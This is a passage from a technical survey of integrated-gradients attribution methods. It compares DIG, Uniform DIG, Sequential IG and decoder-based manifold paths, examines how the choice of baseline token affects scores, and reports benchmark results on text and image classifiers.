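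4. Repeat the search from the anchor until the path has enough points, then finish at the baseline.

There are two rules for choosing the anchor. GREEDY applies MONOTONIZE to every neighbour and picks the one that moves least. MAXCOUNT picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in the allowed range.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, the word is at (1, 1), the baseline is at (0, 0) and $m = 4$. One neighbour is at (0.4, 0.8). Both of its coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so MONOTONIZE leaves it unchanged. Another neighbour is at (0.7, 1.2), and its second coordinate is too large. MONOTONIZE replaces that coordinate with $1 - \tfrac14(1 - 0) = 0.75$, which gives (0.7, 0.75), at a distance of 0.45 from the neighbour. GREEDY picks (0.4, 0.8) because its distance is 0, and MAXCOUNT also picks it because both of its coordinates are already between 0 and 1.

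The two rules can also pick different neighbours. If the neighbours are at (0.5, 3) and (1.01, 1.01), MAXCOUNT picks the first because it has one suitable coordinate, and MONOTONIZE then moves it by 2.25. GREEDY picks the second, which has no suitable coordinates, because MONOTONIZE moves it by only 0.37, to (0.75, 0.75).

For the product $F = x_1x_2$, a path made of straight segments from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.8) and then to (1, 1) gives attributions of 0.70 and 0.30 to the two coordinates, while IG gives 0.5 to each. The word's score is the sum of these attributions, which completeness fixes at 1 for both paths. The path therefore affects word scores only when several words move together, because it then determines how the total is divided among them.

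### Results on sentiment classifiers

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT and two related models, the smaller DistilBERT and the more extensively trained RoBERTa. The models classified sentences or reviews as positive or negative, using three collections of film reviews: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The baseline was the padding token. Three metrics measure what happens when the top 20% of words, ranked by attribution, disappear or stay:

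- Log-odds is the average change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability after replacing the top words with padding. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the average fall in that probability after deleting the top words. Higher is better. (The published formula has the sign reversed.)
- Sufficiency is the average fall in that probability after deleting everything except the top words. Lower is better.

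They also measured the word-approximation error (WAE), the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word embedding:

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min_{v \in V}\,\lVert w^k - v\rVert ,$$

where $w^k$ is a point on the path of the word $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. The table shows four of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Dataset and model | Method | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | WAE |
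|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | IG | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.344 |
| | GREEDY | −1.222 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| | MAXCOUNT | −1.259 | 0.307 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| SST2, BERT | IG | −0.670 | 0.237 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| | GREEDY | −0.879 | 0.292 | 0.374 | 0.249 |
| | MAXCOUNT | −0.777 | 0.272 | 0.377 | 0.173 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | IG | −0.733 | 0.226 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| | GREEDY | −0.683 | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.484 |
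| | MAXCOUNT | −0.470 | 0.121 | 0.213 | 0.470 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | IG | −0.368 | 0.149 | 0.317 | 0.677 |
| | GREEDY | −0.393 | 0.148 | 0.294 | 0.465 |
| | MAXCOUNT | −0.361 | 0.133 | 0.332 | 0.444 |

With natural logarithms, the first two log-odds mean that removing IG's top words typically leaves 39% of the original probability, while removing GREEDY's leaves 29%, a clear gain. But on IMDB with RoBERTa, both versions of DIG do worse than IG on all three metrics.

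Sanyal and Ren count the other eight combinations as wins for DIG on every metric, which is slightly too generous. On Rotten Tomatoes with RoBERTa, neither version of DIG beats IG's comprehensiveness of 0.149. On BERT, multiplying the gradient by the input gives better sufficiency than either version on all three datasets, with a score of 0.366 on SST2, for example.

They also asked people to rank explanations from IG, DIG and GradientSHAP, a related method that averages over random baselines. For each of two combinations of model and dataset, annotators saw 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words with the important words highlighted, along with the model's prediction. The annotators ranked DIG significantly better than IG both times. But they were asked which explanation best justified the prediction, and a highlight on "charming" justifies a positive label whether or not the model used the word.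 The study therefore shows that people find DIG's explanations convincing, but not that the explanations are faithful to the model.

### More steps don't make the sum more accurate

On SST2 with DistilBERT, raising $m$ from 10 to 300 cut IG's average completeness error from 8.1% to 0.7% but increased DIG's from 2.3% to 11.0%.

This happens because extra steps in DIG add new anchors, which change the path instead of dividing it more finely. Sanyal and Ren attribute the growing error to the greater length of the path. The MONOTONIZE step may also contribute. With $m$ steps, each step moves an unsuitable coordinate only $1/m$ of its remaining distance to the baseline. If no anchor is ever suitable for a coordinate, more than a third of its original distance is left after 30 steps. The same is true with 300 steps, because each step is ten times smaller. The path then covers the rest in a single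 jump.

To make the sum more accurate, Sanyal and Ren insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points on the path. Three rounds reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%. But the log-odds got slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181, so the more accurate integral didn't produce a better ranking of the words.

This shows a conflict in DIG's design. A continuous path from one word to another must cross the space between them. Sampling only near words leaves gaps that make the integral inaccurate, but filling them means computing gradients at the points DIG tries to avoid.

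### Is it nearness to words that helps?

In two cases in the table, paths with a lower WAE give worse attributions, contrary to what we would expect if DIG works because its points lie near real words. On SST2 with BERT, MAXCOUNT's points are much closer to real words than GREEDY's (a WAE of 0.173 against 0.249), but MAXCOUNT scores worse on all three metrics. On IMDB with RoBERTa, both versions reduce WAE by about a third compared with IG but score worse than IG.

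Sanyal and Ren report an average correlation of 0.32 between WAE and log-odds, where a positive correlation would support their explanation. The correlation is 1.00 for SST2 with DistilBERT and −0.68 for IMDB with RoBERTa. The correlation for each dataset and model uses only three points (IG, GREEDY and MAXCOUNT), so even 1.00 is weak evidence.

An experiment with random anchors gives another reason for doubt. On IMDB with DistilBERT, IG's log-odds were −0.446 and GREEDY's were −0.878. Choosing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary gave −0.834, about 90% of GREEDY's gain over IG. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that any real word helps, because the path still stays close to the vocabulary. But MONOTONIZE can move a random anchor far from the word it started as, and they don't report WAE for this version. Part of the gain could come from the shape of the path, such as how many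 of its points lie near the original word.

The distance is hard to interpret because a WAE of 0.2 may be small where words are sparse but large where they are crowded. Methods for images can try to stay on a smooth surface of realistic pictures, but words may not form such a surface. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many tokens lie within a growing distance of each token. On a smooth surface, the count would grow as the distance raised to a fixed power, equal to the surface's dimension. In all four models they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the counts around some tokens departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain, and the estimated dimension varied widely between tokens. They didn't test BERT, but their results suggest that a path for text has no obvious surface to follow.

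Even if every point were exactly a word, the sentence might not make sense. DIG chooses the path for each word separately, and embeddings of opposites often lie close together. On the way to the baseline, "not bad" could become something near "never good", which reverses its meaning. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that DIG doesn't strongly enforce a sensible meaning for the whole sentence, and they suggest enforcing it as future work.

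### The baseline token matters more than the path

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) bends the path towards real words, as DIG does, but doesn't let it move as far from the straight line. It places evenly spaced points on the line, looks for real words near each one, and chooses an anchor with GREEDY or MAXCOUNT. MONOTONIZE then adjusts the anchor as before.

They also changed the baseline from the padding token to the mask token, because the mask token brings the model's output closer to zero. For a sequence of 25 identical tokens, the output was 0.05 with the mask token and 0.80 with the padding token.

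On SST2 with DistilBERT, Uniform DIG had log-odds of −1.653, compared with −1.229 for DIG and −0.950 for IG. It also did best on questions whose answers the model has to find in a short passage, where DIG did worse than plain IG. However, the IG scores on SST2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren published for the padding token, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline.

In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) had already tested both tokens on the same models and datasets. The table shows the log-odds on SST2. The last row is Enguehard's own method, which moves one word at a time.

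| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.954 | −1.96 | −0.726 | −1.44 | −0.658 | −0.981 |
| DIG | −1.222 | −1.69 | −0.812 | −0.824 | −0.879 | −0.777 |
| Sequential IG | −1.993 | −2.02 | −1.346 | −1.62 | −1.30 | −1.19 |

Changing the baseline from the padding token to the mask token doubles IG's score on DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Across three datasets, three models and three metrics, DIG beats IG in 25 of 27 comparisons with the padding token, but IG beats DIG in 26 of 27 with the mask token. DIG's original advantage therefore depended on a baseline that was particularly bad for IG.

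Straight-line IG with a mask baseline also beats Uniform DIG on all three metrics on SST2 with DistilBERT (log-odds of −1.96 against −1.653). With BERT, Uniform DIG is slightly ahead on two metrics and IG on the third. The scores come from different papers, but both papers report almost the same results for IG with the padding token, so the comparison is reasonable. These results give little reason to think that the bent path helps when the baseline is the mask token.

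Uniform DIG had a median completeness error of 15% to 31% across the experiments, compared with 30% to 110% for DIG. Both ranges are far above the 5% that Sanyal and Ren used as their limit, so the scores are poor estimates of each word's share of the output.

Enguehard attributes the difference between the tokens to their training. The padding token is not itself trained and could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning, whereas the mask token has replaced all kinds of words during training. This is plausible for models like BERT. A metric that removes words by replacing them with the baseline token could also favour that baseline.

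### Moving one word at a time

Sequential IG addresses the problem of unrealistic sentences by keeping every word fixed except the one it scores. To score "lovely" in "a lovely film", the baseline is "a [mask] film", and only the second embedding moves. For word $i$ and coordinate $j$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha ,$$

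where $\bar{x}^i$ is the sentence with only word $i$ masked. The method adds up the coordinates of each word and then rescales the word scores across the sentence.

Sequential IG did better than IG and DIG in most of Enguehard's comparisons, with either token. Exceptions included comprehensiveness on IMDB with RoBERTa and a mask baseline, where Sequential IG scored 0.404 and IG scored 0.441. Enguehard concludes that keeping the meaning of the in-between sentences close to the original is key to good explanations.

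The method's own completeness property suggests a simpler explanation. Before rescaling, the coordinates of word $i$ add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i),$$

which is the model's output for the sentence minus its output with that word masked. Two runs of the model give this number exactly, without gradients or a path. Any other path for the word would give the same score, including one through real words. The success of Sequential IG therefore can't show that its in-between points are better, because the exact scores don't depend on them.

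Direct masking would also take much less computation. A 25-word sentence needs 26 runs of the model, compared with 250 gradients for Sequential IG with 10 steps per word. Enguehard reports that 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days with BERT on one graphics processor. The paper's comparison doesn't include direct masking. With 10 steps instead of 50, the log-odds on SST2 with BERT worsened from −1.19 to −1.14. Both versions approximate the same numbers, so the difference comes from numerical error.

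Masking one word at a time can give important words scores near zero, which is a known weakness. In "a superb, brilliant film", either adjective may be enough for a positive prediction, so masking one changes little and both get scores near zero. Similarly, for the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), sequential IG gives both features 0, while IG gives each 1/2. For the product $x_1x_2$, sequential IG gives each feature 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output changes by only 1. The method satisfies completeness for each word but not for the sentence. On SST2 with BERT, the sum of its scores differed from the total change in output by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.30 for IG.

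Enguehard also points out that DIG doesn't need a monotone path. The sum only requires the points to be in order along the path, so individual coordinates can go back and forth. Without MONOTONIZE, every point could be a real word, which would make WAE zero. But steps between words are large, and a coordinate that overshoots can produce scores that reflect only the detour, as in the earlier examples of non-monotone paths.

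A later test found less benefit from both of Enguehard's changes. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines (zero, mask, padding and the average embedding) on four collections of texts, using a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The differences were small, but the mask token was consistently the worst. They chose the zero vector, and left DIG out because it hadn't consistently improved on IG with RoBERTa.

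Sequential IG took ten times as long as IG and beat it only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to ten tokens. We would expect this exception from a method equivalent to masking. In a five-word text, the top 20% is a single word, so the metric measures nearly the same effect that Sequential IG uses to rank words. In longer texts, the metric removes several words at once, and their effects can overlap. A difference in ranking may also partly explain why the two studies disagree, since Aghababaei and colleagues rank words by the absolute size of their scores and the other study does not.

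### Tests on larger language models

DIG and its successors come from work on models that classify a sentence or find an answer in a text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested IG on six next-token prediction models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. It used a zero baseline and 20 points on the straight line, and compared IG with multiplying the gradient by the input, which takes a single gradient and no path.

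The two tasks were predicting the last word of a passage from clues spread over many sentences (LAMBADA) and translating German to English. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct token, where a more negative change is better.

| Model | Last word, IG | Last word, gradient × input | Translation, IG | Translation, gradient × input |
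|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

IG was clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equal in five and better in one. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, the differences on the Gemma models almost disappeared, while IG remained worse on both LLaMA models. In this test, following the path took 20 times the computation but never gave a clear advantage that held with both replacements.

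To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked at gradients along the path for one prompt, where LLaMA's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended on the word "Columbia". Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. The researchers link this to the attention sink, language models' tendency to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text. These large gradients dominated the integral and hid the contribution of "Columbia". Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, which may have increased the distortion because opposing coordinates couldn't cancel as they do in the usual sum.

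This is the best direct evidence that unrealistic points can spoil attributions for text. It also shows that the problem occurs near the baseline, where all the tokens are almost zero, rather than midway between two words. Bending the path towards real words might help there, but a better baseline might help just as much. Liu and colleagues didn't test DIG, Uniform DIG or Sequential IG on these models.

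*GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to find the tokens that most influence a model's answer, then steers the model with them. It found IG more reliable than plain gradients and SmoothGrad. This doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, because a plain gradient leaves out the multiplication by the input.

Diffusion language models may offer a better baseline. They start from a text of mask tokens and gradually replace them with words, so their training includes masks at every position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the mask token as the IG baseline and describes the whole path as states on which the model was trained. This argument works for the start of the path, because the model has learned to treat a mask as missing information, but not for the middle, because training uses either the mask or a real token and never a mixture.

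*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) moves the path from the embeddings into one of the model's internal layers. It records the layer's activations once with the prompt masked and once with the prompt present, and integrates along the straight line between them. The scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt, and a negative score means a token works against the model's own completion. Both ends of this path are states the model produces, but the points between them may be states that no text would produce.

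## Can a path through images stay among realistic images?

Word embeddings may not form a surface that a path could follow, but photographs are more likely to. Almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. The rare settings that look like photographs are connected by gradual changes, such as a dog turning its head or daylight fading. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie on or near a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. Because this surface curves, a straight line between two realistic images usually leaves it and passes through unrealistic ones, such as the superimposed truck and goldfinch.

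### Why slopes away from the data are suspect

Training tells a classifier which outputs to return on the training images. It says little about how the output should change when an image leaves the manifold. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image, and the correct output is their shared value. The function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + k\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

fits the data perfectly for any $k$, because the second term is zero whenever the pixels are equal. Its partial derivatives are $1 + k$ and $-k$. If training happens to end at $k = 10$, they are 11 and −10.

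IG from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives these same scores, 11 and −10, even though the two pixels are equal at every point on the path. A path method multiplies each pixel's movement by the effect of changing that pixel alone, and changing one pixel alone leaves the manifold. The data determine the sum of the scores, which is 1, but not how that sum is divided between the pixels. A path through realistic images therefore can't completely remove the influence of untrained slopes. It may still reduce that influence, because real photographs contain some noise, which limits $k$ near the data, while nothing comparable limits the slopes at images far from the data.

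One can object that $k$ is a fact about the network. If a faulty sensor raises $x_1$ alone by 0.1, the output rises by 1.1, and an explanation that omits this would mislead an engineer. On this view, an attribution should describe the function's actual behavior wherever the path evaluates it. The axioms don't decide whether this view is right. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* notes that they constrain the attribution rule rather than the path, and that even the choice of a straight line isn't based on a guarantee of faithfulness.

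The objection is strongest for behaviour close to the input, like the response to the faulty sensor. It is weaker for half-dimmed or superimposed images far from the input. The network really does respond to those images too, but someone asking about the original photograph has no particular interest in those responses, since the intermediate images are only used to divide the credit.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) splits an attribution map into a part that points along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. In the example above, the part along the manifold is (0.5, 0.5) for every $k$. Participants in a user study judged the parts along the manifold to be more structured, without being told that the pictures were explanations. A shorter version, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023), reports that IG and SmoothGrad align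 with the manifold better than plain gradients do. These findings concern how the maps look. The map (0.5, 0.5) is tidier than (11, −10), but it doesn't show the sensitivity the engineer needs to know about.

### Shapes that belong to neither endpoint

Path methods assume that every intermediate image shows each feature somewhere between absent and fully present. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) argue in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* that it is unknown whether the usual paths through images meet this assumption. For example, if the baseline shows a vertical bar and the input shows a horizontal one, the halfway image shows a faint cross. The network may respond to the cross, in which case the method credits pixels for a shape that neither image contains.

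Their solution is to find a baseline on which the network's class scores are nearly the same as on the input, while every pixel differs from the input by at least a set amount. This doesn't use a model of realistic images. They then compare the signs and sizes of the gradients along the path with those at the input, to judge whether a feature counts as more or less present for the model.

The minimum difference prevents the blind spot of a black baseline. But if the outputs at both ends of the path are nearly equal, completeness means the attributions add up to nearly zero, so they no longer explain why the output is high. The gradient test also defines presence by the model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out an intermediate image that shows a cross.

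### A path through a generative model

Other researchers use a second network that has learned what realistic images look like. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called its latent code, and a decoder $D$, which turns a code back into an image. The methods below use variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose training also spreads the codes smoothly, so that codes between those of two real images tend to decode to plausible pictures. All the methods follow the same steps:

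1. Encode the baseline and the input.
2. Choose a series of codes that leads from one to the other.
3. Decode each code into an image.
4. Integrate the classifier's gradient along the decoded images, as for any other path.

In the general formula for path methods, the path is then $\gamma(\alpha) = D(z(\alpha))$, where $z(\alpha)$ is the path through the codes.

Suppose realistic two-pixel images always satisfy $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the decoder is $D(z) = (z, z^2)$. For the product $F = x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the decoded path gives $x_1$ a score of 1/3 and $x_2$ a score of 2/3, while IG gives each 1/2. Both pairs of scores add up to 1.

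A real autoencoder loses some detail, so the path ends at a reconstruction of the input. If this autoencoder turns (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.81), the scores are 0.24 and 0.49. They add up to 0.73, the output for the reconstruction, so completeness holds for the reconstruction but not for the input, whose output is 1.

*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by replacing the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and input. In the example, a final step from (0.9, 0.81) to (1, 1) raises the scores to 0.32 and 0.66, for a total of 0.98. But all the detail the autoencoder lost returns in that one step and is attributed using a single gradient. That detail could matter most to a network that identifies a dog's breed by the texture of its coat.

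### Straight lines and shortest routes between codes

Enhanced IG, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2020 in a study of RNA splicing, follows the straight line between the two codes. This treats the manifold as flat, although equal steps in the code may change the image slightly in one place and greatly in another.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, instead look for a geodesic, the shortest route along the decoder's surface. They start with the straight line between the codes, divided into $T$ steps, and adjust the intermediate codes by gradient descent to reduce

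$$\frac{T}{2}\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\big\lVert D(z_{j+1}) - D(z_j)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Squaring the distances penalizes large jumps. Splitting a distance of 10 into two steps of 5 gives a sum of squares of 50, while steps of 9 and 1 give 82. The decoded images therefore change gradually, but they may not be realistic. A decoder turns any code into an image, even a code unlike that of any training image, and the formula doesn't penalize paths that pass through such codes.

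Zaher and colleagues tested Manifold IG on photographs of pets and flowers. They trained their own VAE for these images, which compressed each one from 110,592 numbers to 9,216, and then trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the photographs. The images along a path over the decoder's surface were therefore of the same kind as the classifiers' training images. This setting is more favourable to the method than explaining an existing network trained on photographs.

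On the pet images, the largest change in the attributions under small changes to the input fell from 0.87 for IG to 0.17 for Manifold IG. A measure of how badly the attributions predict the effect of changing the input fell from 7.65 to 1.86. Zaher and colleagues also altered images imperceptibly so that IG's map matched that of a different image while the network's output stayed the same. They then compared each method's maps before and after the attack, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. On the pet images, the similarity was 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG and 0.36 to 0.48 for IG.

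The attack targeted IG, so its failure against another method isn't surprising, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target Manifold IG. They also note that VAEs can clean up noisy inputs, so the encoder probably removes part of the alteration before the path begins. Enhanced IG has the same advantage, but these numerical comparisons don't include it, so we can't tell from them whether the geodesic helped or whether any path through the autoencoder would have done as well.

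A geodesic can also be defined by the classifier instead of a decoder. *FRInGe* mentions one such method, GeoIG, which measures length in a geometry that the classifier induces. GeoIG requires no generative model, but a short path in that geometry needn't pass through realistic images.

### Guided IG on latent codes

Kim and colleagues object that Enhanced IG and Manifold IG choose the path without using the classifier. Guided IG uses it, but changes selected pixels while their neighbours stay the same, which takes the image off the manifold. Smaller steps don't prevent this. Halving a step halves how far it departs from the manifold's direction, but cuts the manifold's curving over that distance to a quarter, so for small steps the curve can't make up for the departure. The proof of this assumes that the step starts on the manifold, which may not be true of a black baseline.

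Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, applies Guided IG's selection rule to the latent code:

1. Decode the current code, starting from the baseline's.
2. Compute the gradient of the class probability with respect to each number in the code.
3. Select the 5% of numbers with the smallest absolute gradients and move them towards their values in the input's code.
4. Repeat this for 199 steps, then jump to the input.
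5. Compute the attributions along the decoded images.

Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, in a way the decoder has learned from real images.

The tests used 370 photographs of pets, 500 of flowers and 500 from ImageNet, with a zero baseline. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Images and network | IG | Enhanced IG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | IG² | Manifold-Aligned Guided IG |
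|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.382 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.427 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.346 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
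| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.182 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.328 |

Manifold-Aligned Guided IG scores better than Guided IG in all nine rows and has the best score in eight of them. On a larger sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, its lead was small (0.267 against 0.253 for Guided IG).

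Enhanced IG, however, does worse than plain IG in every row, and Manifold IG does worse in eight. If unrealistic intermediate images were the main source of IG's errors, both methods should have done better than IG. Decoding the path helps here only when combined with the guided selection. We can conclude little about geodesics from Manifold IG's results, because Kim and colleagues adjusted its path only twice, whereas Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300 rounds. Even with only two adjustments, Manifold IG took 47 seconds per image, compared with 5 for Manifold-Aligned Guided IG and 1 for IG.

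### How realistic are the decoded images?

Kim and colleagues used ResNet18 features to check whether the images along each path resemble real ones. With Guided IG, 40% of the intermediate images fell within the region that real images occupy, compared with 57% for Manifold-Aligned Guided IG. The distance from the overall distribution of real images was almost the same for both methods (29.9 and 29.8). Kim and colleagues also report that images on the Manifold-Aligned Guided IG path look about 28% more like the input, but that measures closeness to one photograph, not realism.

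The network's outputs are less encouraging. ResNet18's probability for the correct class, averaged along the path, was 0.027 with Guided IG and 0.051 with the new method. With an average of 0.051, the mean probability can exceed one half on at most about a tenth of the path. The network fails to recognise the object in most of the decoded images, and its output rises mainly near the end.

The last jump may account for much of that rise. The published algorithm doesn't exclude numbers that have already reached their final values, so it can keep selecting them and leave numbers with large gradients unchanged until the end. The completeness error would show how much this matters, but Kim and colleagues report it only as 10% to 33% smaller than Guided IG's.

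### Attributions that depend on a second model

These methods require choosing an autoencoder as well as a baseline. On the pet images with ResNet18, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG scored 0.464 with an autoencoder trained on ImageNet and 0.385 with the one from Kandinsky, a text-to-image system. Plain IG scored 0.379. On ImageNet with the same network, the Kandinsky version scored 0.236, below Guided IG's 0.254.

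Better reconstruction didn't lead to better attributions, so an analyst can't choose an autoencoder by its reconstruction error alone. Of the four autoencoders that Kim and colleagues compared on ImageNet with ResNet18, Kandinsky's had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest attribution score. Across all datasets and networks, higher error went with slightly higher scores, although four autoencoders are too few to establish a trend.

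Three of the four autoencoders come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Kim and colleagues use only the autoencoder from each of these models, so their path runs through the model's latent space but doesn't follow the removal of noise.

An attribution map may also reflect the decoder more than the classifier. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the classifier's learned parameters with random ones and scoring how consistently the maps changed. Higher scores indicate stronger dependence on what the classifier learned. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG scored 0.625 and Guided IG 0.308, but Enhanced IG and Manifold IG scored close to zero. IG, which uses no autoencoder, scored 0.073, so the autoencoder isn't the only possible reason for the low scores of Enhanced IG and Manifold IG.

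Relying on a decoder is riskier with medical images. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that a latent path can consist entirely of synthetic images and leave out the patient's actual scan, and that small deviations can distort signs of disease. If the decoder smooths away a small lesion, the decoded path describes the network's response to a scan without it. Ending the path with the real scan restores the lesion, but the classifier's gradient for that last step is still computed on the scan without it.

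### Is a black image on the manifold?

A path can't stay among realistic images if it starts from an unrealistic one. Zaher and colleagues found that their VAE could not reproduce a plain black or white image, so they added such images to its training data. *DNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which generator made an image, describes how autoencoders reproduce images like their training data with small errors and shift others towards the manifold they have learned. A black baseline may therefore decode to a dark texture, and the scores then refer to a baseline the analyst didn't choose.

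Training on black images fixes the reconstruction, but the training data still contain little between a black square and ordinary pictures of pets. Any path from one to the other has to cross that gap, which may be one reason so many of the decoded images in Kim and colleagues' test fell outside the region of real images.

A realistic baseline avoids the gap but no longer represents an input that contains nothing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* tests a latent path between a scan and a counterfactual, which is a version of the scan altered to change the prediction. Both ends can then look like scans, and the attributions explain the difference between two possible patients.

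Researchers have also tried to stay close to the data without a decoder. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes a method for health records that moves the baseline towards the data and changes the speed along the straight line. The speed doesn't affect the exact integral, so any change in the exact scores must come from the baseline. The paper argues that a path through genetic data can use a valid value for every gene variant and still produce a combination that no person has, so it builds its path from the genotypes of observed people. Building a path from real examples is harder with photographs, because even the nearest real image usually differs from the input in almost every pixel.

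## How much do attributions change with the baseline and the path?

The table lists the scores that the variants discussed so far give for the product $F = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1).

| Method | Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IG | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IG | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Expected gradients | four corners of the unit square | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
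| Expected gradients | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blur IG | the blurred input, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral IG | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guided IG | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guided IG | (0, 0.01) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DIG, path through (0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Decoded path along $x_2 = x_1^2$ | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sequential IG, before rescaling | one feature at a time set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

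The function and the input are the same in every row, but the score of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1. Changing the baseline can change the sum of the scores, because a path method's scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If only the path changes, the sum stays at 1 and credit moves from one feature to the other.

For a smooth function of two features, calculus gives the exact amount that moves. Suppose we draw two monotone paths between the same endpoints, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical, both increasing. If path $\gamma$ runs above path $\tilde\gamma$, then

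$$a_1^{\gamma} - a_1^{\tilde\gamma} = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 ,$$

where $R$ is the region between them. The second derivative measures how strongly the features interact. For the product it is 1 everywhere, so the amount is the area between the paths. The decoded path and the diagonal enclose an area of 1/6, which is how far the score of $x_1$ falls, from 1/2 to 1/3. A new path therefore matters only if the features interact in the region between it and the old one.

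### Equal scores can hide different maps

Researchers can compare the attributions, the benchmark results, or the conclusions a reader would draw, and these comparisons can give very different answers.

Attributions can be compared in several ways. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) shrinks the IG scores by a quarter but keeps their proportions, so the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 1. Between IG from (0, 0) and IG from (0, 1), it is 0.71. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, cites a scheme by Krishna and colleagues for checking separately whether two explanations pick the same important features, put them in the same order, and give them the same sign.

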